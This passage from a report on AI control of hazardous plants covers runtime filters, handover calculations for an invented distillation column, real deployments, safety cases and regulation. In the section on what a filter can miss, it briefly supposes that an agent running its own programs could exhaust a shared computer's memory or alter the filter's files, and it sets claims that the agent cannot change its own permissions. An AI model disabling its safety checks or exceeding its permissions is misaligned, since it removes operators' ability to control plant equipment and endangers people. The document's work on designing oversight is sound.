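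Some filters trim an action instead of switching controllers. If the agent requests a feed of 108 per cent but the filter can show only that feeds up to 104 are safe, the filter sends 104. Trimming disturbs the plant less than switching controllers but takes more computing.

Both kinds of filter depend on knowing when the fallback can recover the plant. This knowledge can be hard to get for a complicated fallback, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies it as the main constraint on when to switch. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks made while the system runs can replace a proof of the fallback made beforehand, provided the checks are correct. In the paper's simulated flights, neural networks steered groups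 of F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

Simplex suits an AI agent because its proof doesn't depend on how the agent works. When the supplier updates the language model, the plant doesn't have to verify the filter and fallback again. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that a filter doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. If an update makes the agent propose dangerous changes ten times as often, the fallback will have ten times as many chances to fail.

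### When control of the column must pass to the fallback

Suppose, with invented figures, that the column's level must not pass 90 per cent, and that the trip shuts the feed just above that. The level can rise by at most 2 percentage points a minute. The fallback takes 3 minutes to stop the rise, and the level reading may be wrong by 1 point. Control must pass to the fallback when the reading is:

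90 − (2 × 3) − 1 = 83 per cent

When the reading is 83, the true level may be 84. It can rise another 6 points, to 90, in the 3 minutes before the fallback takes effect.

This assumes the filter checks the level continuously. If it checks once a minute, the reading could pass 83 just after a check and rise 2 points before the next one, so the handover has to come at 81. If it checks only when the agent proposes a change, every five minutes, the handover has to come at 73.

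A predictive filter could sometimes wait longer. If its model shows that the level can't rise by more than 0.5 points a minute under the proposed settings, 87.5 per cent is low enough. This gives the agent more freedom to act, but safety depends more on the model.

The figure for the fastest rise is the most doubtful of the four. In the earlier mass-balance example, the feed was 10 per cent above normal, the drain flow didn't change, and the level rose by 5 points a minute. A maximum of 2 points a minute is right only if the drain opens enough to carry away most of the extra feed. The table shows what happens if the plant sets the handover at 83 and one of its assumptions is wrong.

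| What is really true | Level when the fallback takes effect | Handover level needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every assumption is right | 90% | 83% |
| The reading is 4 points low, not 1 | 93% | 80% |
| The fallback takes 5 minutes, not 3 | 94% | 79% |
| The level rises 5 points a minute, not 2 | 99% | 74% |
| The drain is fully blocked, so the level rises 20 points a minute | Full before the fallback acts | 29% |

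A handover level of 29 per cent is below the column's normal level of 50 per cent, so the agent could never run the column. This fallback is too slow for a full blockage, so the plant would have to rely on the trip or build a faster fallback. For the rise of 5 points a minute, the plant could tighten the agent's limits instead. If it caps the feed at 104 per cent of normal, at most 40 kg a minute more than usual can enter. The level then rises by no more than 2 points a minute, even if the drain doesn't respond, and a handover level of 83 per cent is right again.

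A model learned from plant records can be accurate on average and still be wrong about what an action will do. Luo and colleagues found that their model often based its predictions only on the state of the plant, whatever action was proposed. The fixed rules that had run the plant until then rarely varied their actions, so the model could fit the records well without learning what the actions did. A filter using such a model for the column could forecast the same level for a safe feed rate and a dangerous one. The researchers caught the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

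A stuck level transmitter can defeat the filter. If the agent, the filter and the fallback all use one transmitter, and it sticks at 50 per cent, the reading never reaches 83 and the handover never happens. An operator could start the fallback by hand, but that won't help if the fallback controls the drain using the same reading. Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking for missing signals and for values outside a reasonable range, but 50 per cent is within that range. The filter needs an independent check on the level, such as the mass balance. The fallback should be an action that is safe at any level, such as cutting the feed.

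The accident frequency shows the cost of sharing a transmitter. Suppose the agent would overfill the column once a year, and an independent fallback fails to stop 1 in 100 of these overfills. That adds 0.01 overfills a year and raises the accident frequency by a tenth. Now suppose that a faulty transmitter is behind 1 in 5 of the agent's overfills, and that the filter, the fallback and the operator's alarm all use it. In those cases only the trip is left:

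0.0001 + (0.8 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01) + (0.2 × 0.01) = 0.0021 accidents a year

That is 21 times the original frequency, although the fallback itself is as reliable as before.

### Google's data centres

AI systems have controlled real equipment with barriers like these in place. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. The system cut the energy used for cooling by about 40 per cent, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But operators told the developers that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and by 2018 the AI was changing the settings itself.

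*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence or that break its safety limits, then picks the one that is predicted to use the least energy. The data centre's own control system checks that choice against a separate set of limits before carrying it out. If the AI breaks a limit, control passes smoothly to a neutral state. Staff can also switch to the older rule-based controls at any time.

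Google deliberately limited the AI's range of settings and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. The savings grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months. Gamble and Gao don't report how often any of the safeguards had to act, so the results are better evidence of energy savings than of how well the safeguards work. An overheated data centre can also interrupt services and damage equipment, but it doesn't release flammable vapour, as some hazardous plants can.

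The system certainly used machine learning, but it is less clear whether it used reinforcement learning, in which training favours actions that lead to a higher score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a primary source showing that it wasn't predictive control, which uses a model to plan ahead. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call their own method reinforcement learning and say its core algorithm is similar to the one used in the data centres. The distinction matters little for a plant, because both methods fail if the learned predictions are wrong.

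The building trials by Luo and colleagues are better evidence in one respect, because they compared the AI with the ordinary controller. The two ran each site on alternate days for three months. After the researchers adjusted for weather and demand, the AI used 9 per cent less energy at a university and 13 per cent less at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Both sometimes let readings go outside their limits, the AI about as often as the ordinary controller.

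### Yokogawa's distillation column

The closest real case to the column in the worked example is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Changes in the weather upset the liquid level, and ordinary automatic control couldn't correct for this, so operators adjusted two valves by hand. The equipment maker Yokogawa installed a reinforcement-learning system to do this instead.

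The engineers handed over control in steps. The system first learned on a simulator built from the plant's design information. Engineers then compared its behaviour with past operating data, including records of problems, and worked with experienced operators to check the instructions it gave on live data (Yokogawa, 2022). Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that, for a time, operators typed the AI's valve settings into the control system themselves. The AI began moving the valves directly only after this stage. The plant's existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed in place, and there was a plan for what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

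The AI system works within 5 per cent either side of the target level. It ran for 35 days in early 2022, and then for most of a year after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it ran without problems, that steam use was 40 per cent lower than under manual control, and that the plant decided to adopt it permanently.

The controller ran for a year without a serious failure. That shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such failures happen less than about three times a year, which doesn't establish the 100 per cent reliability that staff at the plant report. All the published results come from the supplier and its customer, who don't say how often an interlock acted or an operator stopped the AI. The record is still valuable, because it shows that a learned controller can do a hard job on a real column through summer and winter.

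### Purdue's research reactor

In 2026, researchers used a computer in Idaho to change the power of a working reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The laboratory that led the demonstration announced it on 13 July, and Patel (2026) reported it in September in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*.

Only part of the PUR-1 demonstration involved machine learning. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), the team first adjusted the power with an ordinary digital control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model that ran in software simulating the reactor's physics. The announcement doesn't make clear how many of the movements in the real reactor the learned model chose. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes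 the same two stages in no more detail.

The system controlled only one auxiliary control rod, which it moved to smooth out small changes in power, and the reactor's own safety systems could overrule it throughout. The reactor is also tiny. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Digital Control System Purdue University*, its licensed power is 10 kilowatts, about as much heat as five household fan heaters, and it trips automatically if certain readings go too high.

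Even a reactor this small can have a shared-instrument problem. In 2021, the NRC cited Purdue for running its reactor above the permitted power several times in 2019 and 2020, after calibration errors had made its power instruments inaccurate. A controller that relied on the same instruments would have held the reactor at the wrong power.

| | Google | Yokogawa | Purdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Neural networks that predict the effect of each action | Reinforcement learning, trained on a simulator | Ordinary control loop, then a reinforcement-learning model |
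| Authority | Cooling settings, in a narrowed range | Two valves on one column | One auxiliary control rod |
| Duration | Nine months by mid-2018 | 35 days, then most of a year, then routine use | Not published |
| Main safeguards | Two sets of checks, rule-based backup, human override | Existing interlocks, return to normal control | The reactor's own safety systems |
| Reported result | About 30% less energy for cooling | 40% less steam than manual control | Steady power, without figures |

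### A language model at simulated controls

Each of these systems took in a fixed set of readings and adjusted a few settings towards a goal that engineers had expressed in numbers. None was a language model. A language model may respond differently to identical readings, and an agent built on one can have a much wider choice of actions. The success of these earlier systems is therefore not automatically evidence that such an agent would succeed.

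The barriers themselves may carry over. Du and Chan suggest treating a language model's hallucination as a disturbance of limited size, like a gust of wind on an aircraft, so that engineers can use existing stability methods. They present this as a template for designers, not a theorem, because somebody still has to show that the error is limited. On the column, the control system could enforce a limit by accepting only target levels from 40 to 60 per cent. The target then can't be wrong by more than 20 points, whatever the model writes.

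*Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a language model as the controller of a simulated reactor. The model has 360 million parameters, far fewer than the one that took the reactor-operator exam. Given a desired power, it writes numbers for moving the control rods. A physics simulator carries out the movement, and the run counts as a success if the reactor ends up close enough to that power.

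When the researchers increased the training set from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the share of runs that ended within 1 per cent of the target rose from 6 to 92 per cent, and errors of more than 10 per cent disappeared. They tested each version in 2,000 runs, so the true rate of such large errors could be as high as about 1 in 670, even under the conditions they tested. The score uses the final power, so it doesn't show by itself whether the power went too high on the way.

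Each run was a single manoeuvre in normal conditions. The study doesn't cover abnormal operation, faulty sensors or the model's uncertainty. Lee and colleagues propose the model only as one component of a system with separate checks and protection. The training examples were balanced across four families of rod movements, but the largest version of the model used a single bank of rods for 95 per cent of its actions. The researchers take this as a sign that it had found the most reliable method. Anyone designing the checks for a plant would also want to know what the model does when that bank is out of service.

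### What a filter can miss

A filter that checks one action at a time can permit a harmful sequence. Suppose the agent moves the column's target level between 40 and 60 per cent all day, changing it every five minutes. Each of the 288 changes is within the filter's limits, and the level never comes near 83 per cent. But the drain valve has to swing with every change, and it may wear until it sticks. The filter therefore also needs limits on running totals, such as how far the valve may travel in a day. In the buildings run by Luo and colleagues, the chillers had to share the work evenly over several weeks. The researchers did not let the AI control the order in which chillers started, because the effects took much longer to appear than those of its other actions.

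Filters also can't correct a wrong goal. An agent told to maximise output may keep the feed at 110 per cent and the level at 60, the top of its range, for weeks. This breaks no rule, but if a fault then raises the level by 5 points a minute, it will reach the 90 per cent limit in 6 minutes, instead of the 8 it would take from the normal level. The agent might also let the pressure climb if nobody gave the filter a pressure limit. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but had great difficulty listing all their limits in advance.

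The calculation of a safe way back assumes the equipment works. If a maintenance crew has locked the feed valve open, the fallback can't cut the feed, and the handover at 83 per cent doesn't help. Auto GCAS monitors the systems it depends on and doesn't start a recovery if one of them has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it pull an aircraft into the ground. A plant should go further and take the agent off control whenever the fallback or the trip is unavailable. The operator can then run the column knowing a barrier is missing.

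The filter itself can be disabled. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex protects a plant only if the decision module and the fallback run correctly in every control cycle, and that an operating system crash could stop both. The design in *S3A* puts them on a separate processor. This separation matters even more with an agent that can run its own programs, since it might fill up a shared computer's memory or change the filter's files without being told to.

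Operators can also undo a correct handover. If the filter starts the fallback at 83 per cent and the feed begins to fall, an operator who thinks the agent is still in control may take this for another of its mistakes and open the feed again. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned a manager several times during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The display has to show which controller is in charge and why it took over, and an alarm should sound at every change.

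Control can also return to the agent too soon. If the agent resumes as soon as the reading drops to 82.9 per cent, it may push the level straight back up, and control will keep switching between the agent and the fallback. Many systems prevent this by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition is met. For the column, that might be a level below 60 per cent and an operator's agreement to restart the agent.

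Operators may switch off a filter that intervenes too often. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots turn it off. Its designers therefore ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions, and made it wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The column's filter can't wait that long, because its fallback needs 3 minutes. If harmless swings in the level often reach 83 per cent, the plant should find a faster fallback or a more accurate level sensor before operators start to bypass the filter.

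## Making the safety case and meeting the regulator's requirements

A plant that has tested its AI adviser, run trials with its crews and put barriers around an agent will have many reports, but no single report shows that the plant is safe. The safety case connects them. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. British nuclear plants have to produce one. American plants submit a safety analysis report instead, and the NRC decides whether it gives reasonable assurance that the public is protected.

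### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the adviser gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 overfill in 100". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as the log of 299 tests without a dangerous answer. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and it usually contains further claims that need their own evidence. For example, the 299 tests support this claim only if the cases were independent and resembled real overfills, the scorers would have recognised a dangerous answer, and the control room uses the tested version.

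A reviewer learns more from challenging these connections than from rereading the log. A good safety case makes that easy by stating, next to each claim, what would prove it wrong. Safety engineers call this a defeater.

### A short case for the adviser

For the column's adviser, the top claim is that the column will still have no more than one accident in 10,000 years. The argument is that the adviser can't start an overfill or weaken the trip, so it can affect only the operator's response. The column then meets this target if crews using the adviser fail no more than 1 time in 10.

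| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser can't change the column | Attempts to write from its account, all rejected, repeated after each upgrade | A shared login that has write access |
| Crews use it only after a level alarm | Access settings and the usage log | Operators who also ask it for advice in normal running |
| Its failure can't disable the alarm or the trip | A list of every network and program they share | A shared component that nobody listed |
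| Crews who use it fail no more than 1 time in 10 | At least 29 simulator runs without a failure, on faults drawn at random | Real faults that the simulator can't produce |
| It doesn't make any kind of fault much harder to handle | Crew results with and without it, for each kind of fault | Too few runs on unfamiliar faults |
| Crews can manage if it stops | Runs in which it goes blank or keeps showing an old answer | Skills that fade over the years |
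| The version in use is the version tested | A record of the model, search software and documents | A change the supplier didn't announce |

The claim about each kind of fault is the weakest part of the argument. If 1 overfill in 20 is unfamiliar, a random set of 29 runs has a 23 per cent chance of including no unfamiliar faults (0.95²⁹). The adviser could then pass the crew trial without being tested on unfamiliar faults, where its advice is worst.

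The plant can run a separate trial on unfamiliar faults, or it can limit the safety case to the faults it has tested and have the adviser give no advice on others. Limiting the case is cheaper, but the case then depends on whether the adviser can detect an unfamiliar fault, and the plant has to test that.

### What the case must add if the AI can write set points

If the AI can change the column's target level or feed rate, the argument for the adviser fails at its first step, because the AI can now start an overfill. The obvious replacement is a claim that the agent rarely does so, but the plant would need decades of operation to support it. It is better to assume that the agent will sometimes do the worst thing its limits allow, and to make the claims about the barriers:

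- The ordinary control system enforces the agent's limits, and no permitted combination of settings raises the level by more than 2 percentage points a minute.
- If the fallback controller takes over at a reading of 83 per cent, it keeps the level below 90.
- The fallback, the operator's alarm and the trip don't all depend on one level transmitter.
- The agent can't alter the filter, the alarm, the trip or its own permissions.
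- The crew can see which controller is in charge, and doesn't undo a correct handover.
- The agent triggers the fallback no more than once a year.

The last claim is there because every call on the fallback is another chance for it to fail. If it fails 1 time in 100, one call a year raises the accident frequency by only a tenth, but one call a day would give the column an accident about once in 270 years. The column has no margin, so the owner would have to accept even the extra tenth or improve the trip. But this claim is easier to check than any claim about the agent's judgement, because the plant can compare it with a log and would know it was false if the fallback acted three times in the first month.

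The weakest part of the agent's safety case is the figure of 2 points a minute, because a fully blocked drain raises the level ten times as fast. The case has to state this, leave blocked drains to the operator and the trip, and estimate how often such blockages occur. Otherwise a reader will assume the fallback covers them.

### The University of York's two methods

A plant that starts its safety case from a blank page can leave out an argument without noticing. Researchers at the University of York publish two methods that guard against this by setting out what to argue at each stage of development. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the part of a system that learns from data. It has six stages:

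1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the learned part.
2. Turn them into measurable targets, for example a maximum wrong-advice rate when the level sensor has frozen.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep the final test data away from the developers.
4. Record how the developers chose and trained the model, and why.
5. Verify the model independently on the data they haven't seen.
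6. Show that it still meets its targets inside the real system, and that the system can tolerate its errors.

The plant can do most of this for a language model it has bought, but not the stages on data and training. The York team designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn one task from examples with known answers. A commercial language model learned from a huge mixture of text, and few people outside the supplier know what was in it. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that nuclear engineers must be able to trace every part of a system's development, and that the unknown data behind commercial models make this impossible. The plant cannot make up for this by testing the model. It can instead base its claims on parts whose origin it knows, such as the fixed software that traces the control logic in GE Vernova's assistant, and treat the model's wording as unproven.

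SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system in its surroundings, and uses AMLAS for the machine-learning part. In the first of its eight stages, developers describe where and how the system will operate. They then look for hazardous situations, define a safe way to operate in each, and carry the resulting requirements through the design. They also deal with failures, verify the finished system, and make an argument about what happens when it operates outside the conditions they designed it for.

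Developers could easily overlook that last argument for the column's agent, because it has authority only during steady running and they might never consider start-up, when the tower at Texas City overfilled. Under SACE they would have to show how the plant detects that steady running has ended, and how the agent gives up control before its assumptions stop being true.

### What the law requires

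The York methods are voluntary. In the United States, the law that most restricts AI at the controls of a reactor is 10 CFR 50.54, a federal regulation that sets conditions on reactor licences and was written for human operators. It allows only licensed operators to manipulate the controls, meaning equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or chain reaction. Staff may work other equipment that could affect the power only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running.

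An AI that only gives advice doesn't manipulate the controls, so the rule doesn't stop a plant from using one. It is less clear whether the rule allows an agent that moves control rods. The regulation doesn't mention AI, and reactors have long had automatic controllers that licensed operators supervise, so a developer could argue that the agent is just another of these. But the NRC treats a trained system as autonomous, not merely automated, and might not accept that argument. A plant should get the NRC's answer in writing before it commits to a design that depends on either interpretation.

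New reactors can now be licensed under an alternative set of rules, Part 53, which the NRC (2026) put into effect on 29 April. Part 53 is optional, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, and took nearly six years to write. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes a new category of "generally licensed" operators for certain plants, particularly those that don't rely on people for their core safety functions, which reduces the need to license operators for a specific site. Part 53 also allows smaller crews and remote operation, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*.

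None of this allows software to hold an operator's licence, since a generally licensed operator is still a person. Reactors licensed under the older rules remain subject to 50.54. Part 53 also requires applicants to assess risk systematically, usually by calculating the probability of accidents, so the developer of a reactor run by an agent would have to account for the agent's failures in some way.

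The European Union's AI Act is the main law written specifically for AI. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its supplier intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of data, keep logs and design for human oversight. The Act explicitly requires that the people overseeing a system be able to recognise automation bias.

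These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

A power station supplies electricity, so an adviser that gives its crew advice on responding to a dangerous pressure could well count as a safety component, though one that finds maintenance records probably wouldn't. The column makes chemicals, which aren't on the list, so its adviser would come under the high-risk rules only by another route, such as the laws on machinery or pressure equipment. Two plants could use identical software on equally dangerous equipment and have different legal duties.

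Chemical plants have general safety laws too. An American plant with enough flammable liquid on site has to review the effects on safety before it changes its technology or procedures. Adding an AI adviser that operators consult during alarms is surely such a change, although the rule doesn't specify how to assess one.

### What the standards add

Regulators in several countries use IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 as a measure of good practice, and contracts often require them, though neither is a law. IEC 61511 contains two limits that were meant for ordinary control systems but matter a great deal for AI.

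A plant may not claim more than a factor of 10 in risk reduction for a protection layer in the ordinary control system. It already claims the full factor for the column's operator, who responds to an alarm from that system. If a good adviser cuts the operator's failure rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20, the plant can't use the improvement to justify a cheaper trip unless it builds the whole alarm function, including the adviser, to the standard for safety systems. But the plant has to count the harm if the adviser makes operators worse, so unless the alarm function meets that standard, an adviser can only leave the column's calculated risk unchanged or increase it.

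The other limit is on how rarely an ordinary control system can be assumed to cause trouble. A plant may not assume fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, which is 0.088 a year, or about one in 11 years. If an assessor applies this to the agent as a separate source of overfills, the column's accident frequency becomes:

(0.1 + 0.088) × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000188 a year, or one accident in about 5,300 years

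That is nearly twice the owner's target, however well the agent performed in testing. A fallback that fails 1 time in 100 would reduce the increase to less than 1 per cent, but only if the plant builds it to IEC 61511, with its own sensor and a way to stop the feed that doesn't depend on the trip's valve. Under the standard, the plant therefore has more reason to spend money on the fallback than on more tests of the agent.

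IEC 61508 covers AI only briefly. Its 2010 edition lists software techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL) and marks AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. A developer who uses it at those levels anyway has to explain why.

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, addressed the subject more fully in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function, AI that developers use only to design one, AI outside the function that can still affect it, and AI that the plant has isolated so well that it can't. The column's agent belongs to the third group because it is outside the trip but affects it by causing more overfills for the trip to stop. The report also covers whether existing safety standards are adequate for a given kind of AI. They aren't adequate for a large language model, whose workings nobody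 can inspect in the usual way.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information rather than requirements. Committees have been turning it into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The specification was still a draft in 2025, so a buyer whose supplier claims to comply with it should ask which draft or edition the supplier means. Even after publication, a technical specification ranks below a full international standard.

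### The three regulators' grid

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out the shared views of the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US. It is the best public indication of what they will ask, though they state that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that one country's approval of a system won't bind the others.

They grade an AI system by how serious its failure would be and by how much it does without a person. The examples from the column are only illustrative.

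| If the AI fails | Can a person check its output in time? | Example from the column |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no effect on safety | Yes | Summarising shift logs |
| Little or no effect on safety | Often not | Adjusting the heating in the control room |
| Serious effect on safety | Yes | Advising the crew during a slow overfill |
| Serious effect on safety | Often not | Changing the feed rate every five minutes |

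The regulators write that when a failure would be serious and nobody has time to check, either the AI has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to limit the damage. The time available matters more here than whether the AI advises or acts. If the drain is fully blocked, the column fills from its normal level in two and a half minutes. A crew that waits half a minute for advice has two minutes left to read it, check it and act, so the adviser belongs in the bottom row for that fault even though it can't operate a valve.

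The regulators also show how a system that looks harmless can affect safety. In their example, an AI tool recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor and place another demand on its protection systems. A similar effect at the column would raise the 0.1 overfills a year at the start of the calculation, and an assessor who looked only at the control room would miss it.

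The three regulators are stricter about evidence than the statistics require. They write that there is no way to quantify an AI component's probability of failure, and that testing alone can't provide significant assurance for most AI systems. A few hundred well-chosen tests can, however, support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 100 for one fixed version, but only for the conditions included in the simulator. The regulators conclude that a system's reliability may have to come from its architecture. They advise using the simplest technology that will do the job and having conventional equipment limit what the AI can do.

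For a control-room adviser, they recommend that the plant collect the existing standards for control rooms, safety software and the classification of equipment, then look for places where those standards don't fit an AI. For each gap, the plant should propose a way to manage the remaining risk. For example, if a standard assumes that the same input always produces the same output, the plant could have fixed software print the diagnosis.

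Between June 2023 and October 2024, Southwest Research Institute did a similar review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), examining the NRC's regulations and more than 500 guides. It found potential gaps in 71 guides, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The largest group concerned periodic testing and monitoring, which the guides assume people will do. On a web page it reviewed on 5 November 2026, which now calls the technology "super intelligence", the NRC still described the framework as generally sufficient for AI.

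Most of the regulations require only that an action be completed, whether by a person or a machine. A few are stricter and require physics-based models for emergency core cooling and steel fracture. The analysts also raised questions that a plant with an agent would have to settle, such as whether operators still need training on controls that only the AI uses, and whether there should be a switch to return those controls to the operators. "Generally sufficient" means that the rules allow an application, though any particular AI might still be rejected.

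### Is advice a safety decision?

In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies warned that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The guidance creates no legal duty, but a company that ignored it would have to justify that choice after an accident. If advice to an operator counts as a safety decision, almost every AI adviser in this field conflicts with the guidance.

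Read as a whole, the agencies' guidance appears to allow an AI system that suggests cutting the feed and leaves the decision to the operator. The agencies list support for operators' decisions among the established or potential uses of AI, and they write that people are ultimately responsible for safety. However, they also say that language models typically belong in the business network, not in operations.

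The same passage gives a reason for doubt, because the agencies base their warning partly on hallucination, which they say would give operators incorrect information for their decisions. They list unsafe operating conditions among the possible results, so they are plainly worried about bad advice as well as AI that acts. By "safety" they mean physical safety in general, which covers far more than the trip.

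A better test than the wording is whether the operator could and would have decided differently. The operator must have time to check the advice, have evidence that doesn't come from the adviser, and reject wrong advice in trials. In the invented trial for the column, crews failed 64 per cent of the time after wrong advice but only 10 per cent of the time without any advice. In most of the failures after wrong advice, the adviser had in effect made the decision, even if an operator carried it out. Similarly, a system on the AI Act's high-risk list can be exempt from the high-risk duties if, among other conditions, it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions.

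By this test, an adviser that only gives advice during a slow overfill can be making the decisions during a fast one. To stay within the agencies' guidance, a plant should restrict the adviser to faults where crews have shown that they can overrule it. For other faults, the adviser could show the conflicting readings and the procedure without a recommendation.

### The dispute over AI in nuclear plants

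Guerra and Khlaaf mostly criticise another use of AI, drafting documents for nuclear licences, but their central argument applies equally to the column's safety case. They write that licensing exists so that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks, and that the documents are only a means to that. Engineers who work out for themselves why the fallback needs three minutes will find out what could make it need five. They won't gain that understanding by having a language model write the passage.

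The two researchers add that automation bias would make it hard for reviewers to find small errors in fluent text. They cite NASA researchers who found no substantiated evidence that language models can write suitable arguments for a safety case, and who warned that automating the work might set people up to fail. In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, AI Now, the research institute that published their report, calls on the US government to ban generative AI from nuclear permitting. But both researchers support nuclear power, and Guerra says in AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants* that it is safe "because we make it safe".

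Some of their evidence is weaker than their argument. Their main accuracy figures come from 2024 models, and the finding that AI slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent is based on tools from early 2025. They also understate their case by putting the reliability expected of nuclear systems at 95 to 99 per cent. The lower figure would let a system fail 1 time in 20, and protection systems often have to do much better. But the point about understanding holds even if the models become far more accurate, because the engineers would learn no more from a faultless draft than from a flawed one.

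Supporters of AI in the control room argue that it can catch problems people miss. Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy described software that would monitor a reactor's data in real time, detect small deviations and recommend action before they grow, according to 404 Media. Three Mile Island is a good argument for this, since the heat of a pipe was a sign of the open valve for more than two hours before anyone acted on it. PRO-AID, from the department's Argonne laboratory, identified a faulty sensor about a minute after the fault began. A plant that catches faults earlier also needs its automatic shutdown systems less often.

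A plan from the Chinese Academy of Sciences goes further. It would use AI from a reactor's design to its maintenance, with physics-based models and a national platform for verifying the system (Zaremba, 2026, *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*). The president of the Chinese Nuclear Society considers the spread of language models inevitable, and the scientists conclude that planning for them is more responsible than trying to keep them out. That is a reason to build the verification platform first, but Zaremba reports no results from it.

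The strongest argument for autonomy comes from reactors designed to shut down and cool themselves without human help. Where that works, the operator isn't a protection layer, so replacing the operator with an AI removes no protection that the accident calculation relies on. A bad decision by the AI would reduce electricity output without making the plant less safe. Part 53 partly reflects this reasoning by relaxing operator licensing requirements at such plants.

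The argument holds only if the safety features work whatever the AI has done beforehand, and if the AI can't switch them off the way the crew at Three Mile Island switched off the emergency pumps. It also doesn't apply to plants whose safety depends on their operators. The column, for example, would have ten times as many accidents with neither its operator nor a replacement barrier. Most of today's reactors are more like the column than the self-cooling designs.

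Bahran estimated that people would intervene less than 5 per cent of the time in normal operation. Khlaaf told 404 Media that the claims were "quite concerning" and included eliminating human intervention. Bahran's estimate leaves some intervention, but so little that operators would lack practice, as Bainbridge warned. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) extends the worry about lost skills to regulators and researchers.

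The two sides also disagree about the regulator. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the White House has weakened the NRC's independence, and that a May 2025 presidential order giving the agency at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor will press it to cut corners. In the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, the NRC's Ho Nieh says the new rules remove friction left over from the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers knew less and had poorer tools for evaluating safety cases. Both could be right, since the old rules could be out of date and the 18-month deadline still too short.

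The NRC is adopting AI for its own work too. Its staff identified 61 possible uses and judged that current AI tools could handle 36 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If an applicant drafts a safety case with one language model and the regulator's staff check it with another, the two models will probably make some of the same errors. The NRC should therefore assign the weakest part of each safety case to reviewers who haven't seen a model's summary of the case.

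## Granting authority in steps and withdrawing it

A safety case covers one system with one set of permissions, so a plant has to make a new case each time it gives an AI more authority. Raising the authority in steps lets the plant collect evidence while mistakes can do little harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical path for learned controllers. Engineers test the controller on scenarios it hasn't seen, stress it in a simulator and replay data through a digital twin. They then run it in shadow mode, in which it logs what it would have done while the existing controller runs the plant. Next, they run a small live trial with guardrails, and they move to full use only after testing the monitoring and the procedure for returning to the existing controller.

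An AI adviser needs some extra steps because its effect depends on who asks for advice and how urgently. This is one possible sequence for the column. The conditions are invented, and some of the figures come from earlier calculations.

| Step | Evidence for entry | What the AI may do | Who is accountable | When it goes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
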